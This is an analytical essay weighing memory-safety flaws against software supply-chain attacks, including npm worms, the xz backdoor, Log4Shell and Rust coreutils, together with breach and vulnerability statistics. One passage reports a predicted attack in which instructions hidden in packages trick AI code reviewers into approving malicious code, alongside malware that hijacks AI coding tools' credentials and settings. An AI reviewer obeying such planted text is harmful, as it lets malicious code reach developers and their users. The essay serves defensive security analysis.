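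On 8 October attackers targeted Tensorlake, which provides isolated environments for AI agents. Researchers flagged the malicious version within minutes, and npm removed it. LiteLLM was compromised again later that month. According to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to publish malicious versions on PyPI and Docker, a service that distributes ready-to-run software.

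Many of the victims in 2026 make AI tools. One reason, according to the security company Trend Micro's account of the March attack on LiteLLM, is that gateways of this kind hold keys for many AI and cloud services, so a thief gets more from each machine. Trend Micro also notes that TeamPCP's campaign was not specifically aimed at AI companies. New, fast-moving projects may simply have weaker release procedures, and security companies have a commercial reason to write about AI.

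### What AI has done for the attackers

Amazon's account of the North Korean campaigns is mainly about who carried them out, and is not evidence that AI drove them. Amazon has "medium confidence" that one North Korean group was behind the attacks on debug and chalk, the March 2026 compromise of axios (a library with more than 100 million weekly downloads), and a small incident in March 2025 involving a package called typo-crypto. It bases this on reused code, similar techniques and overlapping infrastructure. It also suspects that typo-crypto was a rehearsal, because few people downloaded it.

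Malicious packages used to be recognizable by their clumsy English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier attacks. Amazon says that attackers can now use generative AI to produce thousands of lines of plausible code, along with documentation and fake maintainer identities, and can change each copy so that scanners have no fixed pattern to look for. This is a reasonable description of what the technology can do, but Amazon gives no example of a package that AI wrote and no estimate of how many there are. The North Korean group gained access in the debug, chalk and axios attacks by deceiving a maintainer, and Amazon does not say that the group used AI for this or anything else.

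The same discussion covers two ways to exploit AI systems. Attackers can register package names that coding assistants invent, and Amazon predicts that they will hide instructions in packages to trick AI reviewers into approving malicious code. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) combines the two halves of Amazon's post into a claim that neither half supports.

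There is better evidence that attackers exploit developers' AI tools. In a review of its 2025 incidents, AWS describes the August 2025 compromise of Nx, a development toolkit, as an attempt to scale up through generative AI. ChainDrop stole AI tools' credentials, wrote to their settings and used Claude's name. None of this shows that AI increased the number of attacks, but investigators usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote malicious code, so the lack of proof is weak evidence either way.

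### The arithmetic of many dependencies

Even if attackers rarely compromise any particular package, a program with many dependencies has many chances to be unlucky. Suppose each package has a probability $p$ of being compromised in a given year. The chance that it escapes is $1-p$, and if the packages are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them escape is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that attackers compromise at least one is therefore

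$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.01%, or one package in 10,000, and $n$ = 1,000, the chance is about 9.5% a year. It is 11% for the average application in Black Duck's 2026 audit, which has 1,180 open-source components, and 1% for a program with 100 dependencies.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on $p$. With 1,000 dependencies, a $p$ of 0.001% gives a 1% chance and a $p$ of 0.1% gives a 63% chance. The attacks in the table above hit about 1,100 npm packages in a little over three months. If npm has three or four million packages, that is around 0.03% of them, so 0.01% a year is not exaggerated for npm. But many of the 1,100 belonged to one company, and few outsiders would have installed those.

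The assumption that packages are compromised independently is the weaker one, because one stolen account often exposes many packages. If 300 people maintain a program's 1,000 dependencies and attackers have a 0.01% chance per year of getting into each person's account, the yearly risk of at least one compromise is about 3%, compared with 9.5% if each package were compromised independently at that rate. Worms can also spread compromises between unrelated maintainers. This clustering makes a compromise less likely in any given year but more severe, because several dependencies can become malicious at once.

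The formula also counts compromised dependencies, but a project is harmed only if it installs the malicious version while it is available. If that window is 100 minutes, as it was for keyv, a project that updates once a week at a random time has about a 1% chance of installing it, which cuts the 9.5% to roughly 0.1% a year. A project that updates daily faces a risk of about 0.7% a year, and a large company whose build servers fetch the newest versions every few minutes faces nearly the full 9.5%.

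### Downloads and victims

The download figures in reports of these attacks show how popular the packages normally are, and are a poor guide to how many people installed a malicious version. ChainDrop's packages together get about two billion downloads a month. At its usual rate, keyv would have had around 1.5 million downloads during those 100 minutes, and many of those would have been of older, safe versions.

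StepSecurity looked for victims by searching about 44,000 automated runs of public projects, covering eight hours, for contact with the attackers' server. Fifteen runs matched. Five were StepSecurity's own tests, and the other ten belonged to Backstage, an open-source tool for building developer portals. Backstage had fixed its dependency versions in a lockfile, which normally protects against a sudden malicious update, but its tests create a new application each time and install the latest version of everything. Likhith found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials. The affected jobs held only a temporary token that expired when they finished.

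That search covered only public projects that use StepSecurity's monitoring, so it would have missed most private companies. Unit 42 saw the worm run in ten separate environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, across five accounts, that matched its way of storing stolen data. The worm must also have hit people with publishing rights, since it used their credentials to infect the 433 other packages. The known damage is therefore far smaller than two billion downloads might suggest.

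The debug and chalk attack had a similar outcome. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz that the malicious versions affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. The attackers were after only a little cryptocurrency. They could have done more harm with the same access, and researchers who spoke to Krebs on Security (2025) thought the world had been lucky.

Quick removal doesn't always keep the damage small. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes in March, yet CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* reports that the attack potentially exposed 434,000 automated build pipelines. LiteLLM normally has 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes, so downloads in that window can hardly account for all of the pipelines. SOCRadar notes that the wider theft of credentials had begun days earlier, and the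 434,000 probably includes machines that TeamPCP reached by other routes, such as the compromised version of Trivy.

Some malicious packages also last much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Forty thousand downloads over three years is very few for npm, which may be why the packages lasted. Attackers who publish obscure packages generally reach fewer victims than those who take over popular ones, but over a longer period.

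Removing a package from npm also doesn't help people who have already installed it. The stolen credentials work until their owners replace them, and the copies ChainDrop left in project settings could restart it after the package was removed. The worm took three minutes to infect its first outside package, and the first public warning took 42 minutes, so faster removal would have limited the spread but probably not prevented it.

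### Whether attackers have moved over from memory errors

Package attacks have clearly increased since 2025, but this does not show that attackers gave up on memory errors. Showing that would require finding groups that used to exploit memory errors and now steal publishing credentials, and neither Amazon nor Unit 42 identifies one. TechRadar's *How open-source malware is re-targeting UK supply chains*, an opinion piece by a security vendor, describes attackers shifting from secretly mining cryptocurrency to stealing credentials. Malicious packages do both, so the shift took place within supply-chain attacks.

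The timing doesn't fit well either. Memory errors in Android began to fall after 2019, about six years before the first Shai-Hulud worm, and memory errors still made up most of Chromium's serious flaws in 2024. If a shortage of memory errors were driving attackers to packages, they should have moved first where those errors had become scarce. npm doesn't fit that pattern, because the JavaScript code in its packages had few memory errors to begin with.

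The attackers also want different things. The people who exploited the WebP flaw were probably trying to spy on a particular person's phone, and a poisoned JavaScript package would have been a poor way to do it. If memory errors in phones became too expensive to exploit, a spyware company would be more likely to look for logic errors in the same phone, or to trick its owner. Criminals who want cryptocurrency or cloud credentials don't care whose machine they get into, so package attacks suit them regardless of how much it costs to exploit memory errors.

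The increase has simpler explanations. Projects release and install software more automatically than they used to, so an attacker with one stolen account can do more damage in an hour. The early attacks worked, and since May 2026 anyone has been able to start from TeamPCP's published code instead of writing a worm from scratch.

The main risk could move to the supply chain even if no attackers switch from exploiting memory errors to attacking packages. If memory errors become less common while package attacks grow, package attacks will make up a larger share of security incidents. This requires only that defences against memory errors improve faster than defences against stolen credentials. If attackers are switching, however, each success against memory errors will be partly offset by more attacks on package registries. So far there is good evidence that package attacks are growing, but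 very little that switching is the cause.

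## The view that attack surface matters more than programming language

The third view is that what a system exposes, what it trusts and what permissions it has matter more than its programming language. Two critics made this case in 2024, when US agencies were urging developers to move away from C and C++.

Hackaday's *The White House Memory Safety Appeal Is A Security Red Herring* starts from the dozen vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most in 2022. The top one, in Fortinet's software for remote access to company networks, came from a missing check on file paths. Three more, in Microsoft's mail server Exchange, came from similar omissions, including poor login checks. Hackaday concludes that a focus on memory safety is misplaced while programmers keep leaving out basic checks.

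A list of this kind is biased towards flaws in servers that thousands of companies connect to the internet, because criminals can attack those servers in bulk. The WebP exploit, which attackers probably used against a few chosen phones, would be unlikely to appear on it however much harm it did, so the list is good evidence about company servers but weak evidence about phones and browsers.

In *C++ Safety, In Context*, Sutter (2024) criticises how people use the 70% figure for memory errors. He says no security expert he knows believes that moving all the world's code to memory-safe languages would cut vulnerabilities, data breaches and ransomware attacks by 70%. Many of the worst breaches of 2023 had other causes, such as cloud passwords left in public GitHub repositories and badly configured servers.

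Microsoft's 70% figure covers all the vulnerabilities it fixes in a year, as quoted in Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for the browser's developers. Sutter isn't quite right to describe it as a share of the flaws that a programming language can cause. But Microsoft writes a great deal of C and C++, so his main point holds. A bank whose systems run on Java can't expect a 70% improvement from a change of language.

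Sutter chairs the committee that standardises C++, so he has an interest in the language's future, but he concedes that even experienced developers easily write vulnerabilities that C++ silently accepts. Hackaday, by contrast, claims that C++ programmers avoid most memory errors if they stay away from the parts inherited from C. Sutter wants compilers to enforce safety rules by default, and estimates that this could remove 98% of the main kinds of memory error from new and updated C++ code. He thinks language safety is worth having but isn't the biggest part of security.

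### Log4Shell

Hackaday and Sutter both cite Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record what they do. The flaw became public in December 2021. According to the official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), Log4j's developers accepted a volunteer's feature in 2013 that let the library look up data through JNDI, a Java service for finding things by name.

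The feature also acted on lookup instructions inside the text Log4j was recording. Programs record many things that strangers send them, such as the name someone types into a login form, so an attacker could send text that made the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022) notes that people had warned about the dangers of JNDI several times before.

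No step in this attack involves a memory error. Log4j read only memory it was allowed to read, and Java ran the downloaded code because the library instructed it to. The language still mattered, because Java, though memory-safe, makes it easy for a running program to load new code from elsewhere, and Rust and C do not.

Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and nobody had a list of where it was. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of work for one person. The Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, although nobody collects reliable figures. It expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

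Log4Shell also shows why the attack-surface view is hard to put into practice. Companies can't shrink a surface they don't know about, and few would have counted their logs as part of it. Restricting permissions works better here because it doesn't depend on knowing where the flaw is. A server that can't open connections to unknown machines can't fetch the attacker's code, whichever library makes the request.

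### The xz backdoor

The flaw in xz was deliberate. xz is a compression tool, and many Linux programs use its library, liblzma. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and eventually became co-maintainer with its founder, Lasse Collin. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan could then add code without anyone else's approval.

Tan used this access to hide a backdoor in early 2024. The engineer Andres Freund found it in March because remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time (Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Some of the malicious material was in data files that looked like test samples. The rest was only in the release archives that Linux distributions download, so people reading the public source code would not have seen that part. Solar Designer (2024), in *Re*, quotes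 Freund explaining that a disguised script ran near the start of the build and used the fake test files.

The compromised library, liblzma, checked for hidden commands at the start of an SSH session, the standard way to log in to a remote server. OpenSSH, the usual SSH software, doesn't need liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified it to work with another system component that did. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) notes that Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this change, so their SSH servers did not load the library. The change added a small convenience, but it also made the security of remote logins on millions of servers depend on the maintainers of a compression project.

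xz is written in C, but a rewrite in Rust would not have stopped Tan. The malicious code was already compiled when the build script added it, so no compiler would have checked it. Safe Rust can also open files, contact servers and run commands, because ordinary programs need to. Rust's tools would have given Tan similar hiding places, too. The Hacker News' *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) reports that the poisoned test files ended up in liblzma-sys, a Rust package that wraps the C library. The files were in the package on crates.io but missing from the archives on GitHub, so there too the published package differed from the public source. (They should have been harmless there, because they did nothing without the script in xz's own build.)

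### Flaws that remain in Rust programs

Rust programs have plenty of flaws that attackers can reach, and AI agents have made them easier to find. *rust-in-peace* (Sergey Gordeychik, August 2026) reports a survey in which agents searched popular Rust packages and some larger programs that use them. Gordeychik confirmed 63 findings, each reproduced by a working test against the real code. He sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had resolved 33 by the time he wrote.

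The confirmed findings include crashes on hostile input, inputs that make a program do excessive work, and ordinary logic errors. They also include unsound functions and numbers truncated before they reach unsafe code, both of which can cause memory errors. Gordeychik doesn't say how many findings were of each kind or how much code the agents searched, so the survey can't be used to check Google's figure of 0.2 memory errors per million lines of Rust code in Android.

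Several findings mattered more because of where the package sat. A flaw in a package that reads images or text can be reachable from a browser or server two or three dependencies up without the top-level program's developers noticing. Two of the bugs were in Chromium's Rust image code, three in text-drawing libraries and six in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Gordeychik adds that a fix deep in the tree doesn't help until every package in between publishes an update and every application adopts it. This slightly overstates the problem, because Rust's package manager, Cargo, can usually take a compatible fix without new versions of the packages in between, though the application's developers still have to update and release.

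The Rust version of coreutils allows a more direct comparison between languages. Coreutils is the set of about 100 basic commands, such as `ls` and `cp`, that almost every Linux system uses. Ubuntu switched from the GNU version, written in C, to the Rust version in late 2025, and its publisher Canonical paid the security firm Zellic to audit the new code. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues, 44 of which received CVE numbers.

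None of the 44 flaws was a memory error. The largest group was races, in which an attacker swaps a file after a command checks it but before the command acts on it. Others set permissions too late or hid failures. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* identifies the `chroot` flaw as the worst, because the command could run an attacker's code with full administrator rights. Ubuntu kept the C versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` for its April 2026 release because of the races. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, found three of the listed flaws still present in a fully updated system, although he works on the GNU version and admits he may overrate them.

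*Rust Coreutils* (Ledru, Tardieu and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that GNU coreutils, the C version, has had only 11 CVEs in its long history, two of them memory errors. Auditors had just searched the new Rust code thoroughly, while the C code had had decades to mature, so the low count doesn't show that Rust made coreutils less secure. The C code also had more than two memory errors. corrode lists nine that GNU's release notes have mentioned since 2021, and gives no CVE number for most of them. Attackers rarely get to choose the input to these commands, so few of the bugs were worth reporting as vulnerabilities. Mistakes about files and permissions were more serious because the commands often run with administrator rights.

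corrode also observes that the races are in some ways easier to avoid in C. C programmers tend to open a file once and keep working on the open file, while Rust's most convenient functions take a file's name and look it up again each time. Here the safer language made a different kind of mistake more likely.

### Whether safe languages enlarge the surface

C has no standard package registry, so C projects often write the code they need or copy it in, while adding an outside package to a Rust project takes one line. The C and Rust versions of coreutils show how much difference this can make. Ledru, who leads the Rust version, and his co-authors counted eight direct dependencies in it, which bring in 110 outside packages in the finished program and 213 including those used for building and testing. Counting dependencies, the Rust code grows from about 90,000 lines to more than 3 million. The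 GNU version grows from about 60,000 to nearly 200,000, and nearly all of the extra code comes from the GNU project itself.

Much of the 3 million lines never runs, but any of the packages' maintainers could add malicious code. The Rust project tries to avoid new packages with a single maintainer and has taken over some abandoned packages. Zellic's audit did not evaluate how the software is built and packaged. When a reader asked Ubuntu whether anyone had audited the dependencies, a developer replied that supply-chain security was still a work in progress.

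Other memory-safe languages vary widely in how many dependencies their packages have. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted direct and transitive dependencies for 50 popular packages in each of ten registries.

| Registry | Language | Average number of dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 83.7 |
| Maven Central | Java | 80.3 |
| Go Modules | Go | 34.9 |
| crates.io | Rust | 28.8 |
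| PyPI | Python | 10.2 |

The 2017 comparison of package registries found more dependencies in Rust packages than in npm ones, and sampling probably explains much of its disagreement with Arafat. Arafat chose popular packages, many of which are basic building blocks with few dependencies. Fifty packages is also a small sample when the counts vary this much. Memory safety doesn't require large dependency trees, since Python's average is about an eighth of JavaScript's. The habits of each language's programmers and the size of its standard library seem to matter more than memory safety.

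Rust does have one feature that helps attackers. A package can include a build script, a program that Cargo runs automatically on the developer's machine before it compiles the package. npm now requires approval for the equivalent scripts. Attackers were using build scripts by August 2023, when a new user uploaded nine packages with names close to those of popular ones. Their build scripts sent details of the developer's computer to a Telegram channel (Harvey (2023), in *crates.io Postmortem*).

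Until recently, most attacks on crates.io were imitations of this kind and affected few people. In September 2025, Pearce (2025), in *crates.io*, reported two malicious packages that searched for cryptocurrency keys, the more popular of which, faster_log, had 7,181 downloads. Two more, which crates.io's team removed in December, had more than 7,000 each (Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2025)). No other package on the registry depended on them, and a few thousand downloads can come largely from automated copying. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Time_calibrators package* (2026) describes a malicious package from March 2026 that was available for about three hours, with no evidence of real downloads. By February 2026, such cases were so common that the registry's team stopped announcing each one on its blog, since the vast majority had no evidence of real use (Harvey (2026), in *crates.io*).

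The attack of 20 August 2026 was more serious. Somebody used the maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of three established packages. The best known was arrayref, a small utility with about 245 million downloads, according to Benamou (2026), in *Compromised Rust crates on crates.io silently execute malware at build time*. The new version added a dependency called proc-macro1, whose name imitates the very common proc-macro2, and its build script downloaded the attackers' program. Proc-macro1 was arrayref's first dependency in ten years, according to Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack*. The attackers also marked the latest good versions as withdrawn, presumably to steer projects towards the malicious ones.

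The Rust security team received a report about proc-macro1 at 07:15 UTC, the same minute that the malicious arrayref appeared. The other two hijacked packages followed about 20 minutes later. According to *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026), the three malicious versions stayed online for 86, 90 and 107 minutes, close to keyv's 100 minutes on npm. But this attack hijacked three packages, while ChainDrop reached more than 400, and nobody has reported a worm spreading through crates.io. Rust projects also use lockfiles by default.

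A team that moves from C to Rust can avoid most of this added risk by using fewer packages, but that means writing more code itself.

### How surface and language combine

Defenders of memory-safe languages can accept nearly all of this and still think the conclusion is wrong. The amount of exposed code determines how many places an attacker can try, and the language affects how many exploitable flaws each place contains. The expected number of flaws within an attacker's reach is therefore a product:

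$$N = S\,(m + o)$$

Here $S$ is the amount of exposed code in millions of lines, $m$ is the density of memory errors and $o$ is the density of all other exploitable flaws. Suppose a C++ program has 70 memory errors and 30 other flaws per million lines, and exposes 200,000 lines. Attackers can reach 14 memory errors and 6 other flaws, or 20 in all. Suppose Rust has one-thirtieth as many memory errors per million lines, the cautious estimate from Android's figures, and the same number of other flaws.

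| Exposed code | Reachable flaws in C++ | Reachable flaws in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 lines | 20 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 lines | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20,000 lines | 2 | 0.65 |

Rust cuts the number of flaws by about two-thirds in every row, however small the surface. Removing 90% of the surface helps more than changing the language, but few programs can remove that much. The comparison depends on the share of flaws that are memory errors. If it is 70%, matching Rust means removing about two-thirds of the surface. If it is 18%, as in GNU coreutils' CVE record, removing a fifth is enough. Moving from Java to Rust would add no memory-safety protection against a flaw like Log4Shell.

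The harm a flaw can do also depends on the permissions of the code that contains it. Chromium's developers sandbox much of the browser, so an attacker who takes over one part can do little without a second flaw. If only one attack in ten gets out of the sandbox, the 20 flaws do roughly as much harm as two would without it. For this reason, the Rule of 2 in their guideline allows new code to have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, it uses an unsafe language, or it runs with high privilege. To display a PNG image, for instance, Chromium can decode the file in a sandbox and pass only the plain pixels to the privileged part.

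The formula understates the importance of language in one respect, because it counts all flaws equally. A memory error often lets an attacker take over the whole program with all its permissions, while a typical logic error exposes only what the faulty function handles. Log4Shell, a logic error that gave attackers full control, was an exception.

It also leaves out the added risk of malicious packages. At the illustrative rate of one compromise per 10,000 packages a year, the 110 outside packages in Rust coreutils have about a 1.1% chance each year of including a compromised one. The risk to users is lower because most malicious versions are available only briefly. A rewrite that removes few serious memory errors and adds many packages could therefore make a program less secure.

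Programming language matters most in large programs that must accept complicated input from strangers. Gaynor lists network software, media decoders, operating-system kernels and the programs that enforce sandboxes as examples. Browser developers can shrink the attack surface only so far, because a browser has to open web pages. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were obviously memory corruption.

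Attack surface and permissions matter more than programming language for business websites and cloud services, most of which already run on Java, Python or JavaScript. Their owners gain more from closing unused access, checking logins and limiting what each server may contact than from changing languages. The same is true of administrators' tools like coreutils, where the danger comes from running with high privileges among files that other users can change. On developers' computers and build servers, the most important factors are whose code runs and which credentials it can read.

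## How often each problem occurs and how far the counts compare

Whether memory errors or package attacks are the larger problem depends on what one counts. Researchers who study memory errors mostly count flaws that developers have found and fixed, while those who study package attacks count malicious packages. Victims care about how many break-ins each problem causes, but the best-known breach statistics don't separate the two.

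### Where the 70% figures come from

The claim that memory errors cause about 70% of vulnerabilities goes back to Microsoft and Chromium. *Why the Rust Programming Language Is Not a Silver Bullet* (Yang, 2024) dates Microsoft's figure to 2019 and describes it as a share of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the company's products. *Rust Won't Save Us* (Hanley, 2024) calls it a share of the flaws in Windows. Yang's description is closer, since Microsoft counted all the vulnerabilities it fixed through security updates in a year.

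Chromium's developers counted only high-severity and critical bugs, 912 of them from 2015 onwards. Memory errors tend to get high severity ratings, so their share would probably be lower if minor bugs were included, and the agreement between the two figures is partly a coincidence.

Both organisations maintain tens of millions of lines of C and C++, so their figures don't describe software in general. They also don't hold for every large C and C++ project, since Android's share has fallen below 20%. In a study of critical open-source projects published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, 55% of all lines were in memory-unsafe languages, and the median share among the ten largest projects was 62.5%. The study also traced the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages, and all three relied on components written in unsafe ones.

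The closest thing to a census of vulnerabilities in all kinds of software is MITRE's yearly ranking of weakness types, which combines how often each type occurs with how severe its cases are. The latest edition, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), covers about 39,000 CVEs from June 2024 to June 2025. Web flaws rank highest, with cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. In SQL injection, text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. The highest-ranked memory error is the out-of-bounds write in fifth place, followed by use-after-free in seventh and out-of-bounds read in eighth.

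The out-of-bounds write ranked second a year earlier, but its drop doesn't necessarily mean that programmers are making fewer such errors. Three specific kinds of buffer overflow entered the list in 2025 without a rank for the previous year, probably because MITRE stopped converting specific labels into broader ones. Splitting one problem among four labels lowers the rank of each.

The ranking also leaves out many web flaws, because CVEs mostly cover products that many customers run. A bank that finds an injection flaw in its own website will usually fix it without requesting a CVE.

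### The flaws that attackers use

Few published vulnerabilities (CVEs) are known to have been exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a CVE to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue only after confirming that attackers have used it. Aviatrix (2026), a security company, analysed all 1,612 entries from the catalogue's launch in November 2021 to 5 June 2026. Over the same years the US vulnerability database published 200,630 CVEs, so about eight in every thousand reached the catalogue.

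Of the 1,236 entries with a known weakness type, 379 (31%) were memory errors and 22% were injection flaws. Another 376 entries have no known type. Memory errors would make up 24% of all entries if none of these were memory errors, and 47% if all of them were. Aviatrix expects the true share to be above 31%, because the unclassified entries are mostly older and older flaws are more often memory corruption.

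The figure may not describe the present well, because CISA spent 2022 adding old cases to the catalogue, some of them disclosed in 2010. MITRE's data allow a check limited to recent flaws. According to its *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026), 182 of the CVEs published between June 2024 and June 2025 were in the catalogue by mid-January 2026. The memory errors in MITRE's top 25 account for 39 of them (14 use-after-frees, 12 out-of-bounds writes, 10 buffer overflows and 3 out-of-bounds reads), or about 21%. This total is rough because one CVE can carry several labels and rarer kinds of memory error don't appear in the top 25.

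Even at 21%, attackers use memory errors more than their place in the general ranking would suggest. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks use-after-free second and out-of-bounds write third among exploited flaws, behind command injection, in which the server runs an attacker's input as a command. Cross-site scripting is first in the general ranking but tenth among exploited flaws. Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request, is third in the general ranking, but none of its cases in the period had reached the catalogue.

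The labels themselves are unreliable, as two accounts of CISA's August 2026 review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 show. *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) lists "improper input validation" and memory errors as the most reliable ways in for attackers. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) lists six weaknesses that the review names as the main causes of compromise, and none of them is a memory error. Gale adds that improper input validation is the most common weakness in the whole catalogue, yet only two of MITRE's 182 recent cases have that label.

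Much of this confusion arises because one mistake can have two correct labels. If a C program reads `scores[i]` without checking `i`, one analyst could classify this as an out-of-bounds read and another as improper input validation.

CISA's catalogue is also far from complete. Gale notes that the company VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports that Miggo Security found the catalogue reflects only a small part of the risk in open-source code. Both companies sell products that promise to fill the gap. CISA has good reason to be slow, because an entry obliges federal agencies to act.

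Aviatrix found that attackers could exploit 61% of the catalogue's entries over a network without logging in, and that 42% of all entries also required no user action or special conditions. This supports the attack-surface view, although the catalogue, like the list Hackaday used, is biased towards mass attacks on exposed servers.

Google's yearly count of zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a fix was available, covers more of the quiet attacks on individuals. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the 2025 total, or about 32 flaws. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups.

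Better defences can raise this count. Several of the phone attacks in 2025 chained three or more flaws because phones now have more barriers to get through. An attack that used to need one flaw and now needs three adds three to the total, although the victim is no worse off and the attacker had to work harder.

Google's count also bears on whether attackers have moved from exploiting memory errors to attacking packages. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean state groups in 2024 and none in 2025, when Amazon believes a North Korean group attacked the debug and chalk packages. These figures are consistent with a switch but don't establish one, because five is a small number, North Korea has several hacking groups, and Charrier and colleagues don't say how many of the five were memory errors. Google's count also leaves out undetected attacks.

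### Break-ins

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report counts break-ins rather than flaws. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). That period includes the debug and chalk attack and the first Shai-Hulud worm but ends before the TeamPCP campaigns and ChainDrop.

According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploitation overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from the 30% that DomainTools (2025) quotes from the previous edition.

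Verizon's 48% covers much more than malicious packages, although its phrase "third-party supply chain breaches" encourages a narrower reading. Verizon introduced the category in the 2024 edition to cover break-ins through a business partner's systems, tampering with software, and flaws in software that another company wrote. The 2026 figure seems to continue the same series, since Verizon gives the increase as 60% and 48% is 60% more than the earlier 30%. If so, a breach through a flaw in a company's Cisco or Fortinet equipment counts toward both the 31% and the 48%.

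If every exploited flaw were in third-party software, only 17% of breaches would involve a third party in some other way. That 17% would include package attacks as well as breaches through hacked suppliers, cloud services and payroll firms. The share is probably larger, because some exploited flaws were likely in the victims' own software, but Verizon's headline figures don't show how much of it is package attacks.

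If breaches used the various kinds of flaw in the same proportions as the lists above, where memory errors make up 21% to 35%, then roughly 7% to 11% of all breaches would have started with a memory error. This estimate is probably too high, because the lists count each flaw once, however many victims it was used against. Criminals who break into thousands of companies tend to reuse a few easy flaws in exposed servers, while a spyware company may use a memory error against a dozen phones.

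Verizon's figures may also count some breaches that began with package attacks under stolen credentials. Several of the largest package attacks of 2025 and 2026, including the Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop worms, stole credentials. If an attacker uses a stolen key to log in to a company's cloud account a month later, an investigator who can't trace the key back to the package will record the breach as one of stolen credentials.

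### Malicious packages

Sonatype, a security company that also runs the main Java registry, counted more than 450,000 new malicious packages in 2025 across npm, PyPI and other registries.

A large part of that is spam. In November 2025 AWS reported more than 150,000 npm packages from a single scheme, published automatically to collect tokens from tea.xyz, which rewards open-source developers in cryptocurrency. The packages wasted space on the registry but contained nothing that would steal from people who installed them. AWS passed its findings to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which keeps a public list of malicious packages, so yearly totals based on that list also include spam.

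Sonatype's total probably includes the tea.xyz packages, in which case this one scheme accounts for about a third of it. The full share of spam must be higher, but any exact percentage would depend on how the counter separated spam from malware, and there is no agreed way to do that. Researchers who test companies' defences also publish harmless packages that scanners can flag as malicious.

The six npm attacks described earlier, from SAP's developer tools in April 2026 to ChainDrop in August, affected about 1,100 packages, or about a quarter of one percent of Sonatype's total for the previous year. These packages already had users, so they probably did more damage than the hundreds of thousands that people had no reason to install.

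### Why the units don't match

The table sets the main measures side by side.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | Memory errors: about 70% | Vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes in a year | Other companies' software, and whether anyone used the flaw |
| Chromium | Memory errors: about 70% | 912 serious bugs in one browser | Minor bugs and all other software |
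| MITRE's top 25 | Weakness types, with the first memory error in fifth place | About 39,000 CVEs | Most flaws in companies' own websites |
| Aviatrix on CISA's catalogue | Memory errors: 31% | 1,236 classified entries since 2021 | 376 unclassified entries, and exploited flaws CISA hasn't confirmed |
| Charrier and colleagues | Memory errors: about 35% | 90 zero-days in 2025 | Undetected attacks, and flaws first used after the fix |
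| Verizon on exploitation | Breaches through a vulnerability: 31% | Breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Which kind of flaw |
| Verizon on third parties | Breaches involving a third party: 48% | The same breaches | How many involved a malicious package |
| Sonatype | New malicious packages: over 450,000 | No total | Whether anyone installed them |

The first five rows exclude ordinary malicious packages, because a CVE normally records a mistake and these packages are deliberate. The xz backdoor, which received a CVE number, is an exception. The last row counts only malicious packages. Verizon's is the only percentage in the table with both problems in its denominator, and neither appears separately there.

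The ratios between the raw counts are correct, but they don't measure risk, and they vary widely with what is counted. In 2025 there were about 48,000 CVEs and 450,000 malicious packages, or nine packages for every CVE (six without the tea.xyz scheme). CISA added 245 exploited flaws to its catalogue that year, so there were more than 1,800 malicious packages for each one. Counting attack campaigns instead of packages reverses the result. CISA has added 324 exploited flaws this year, 54 times the number of npm campaigns in spring and summer 2026, which was six.

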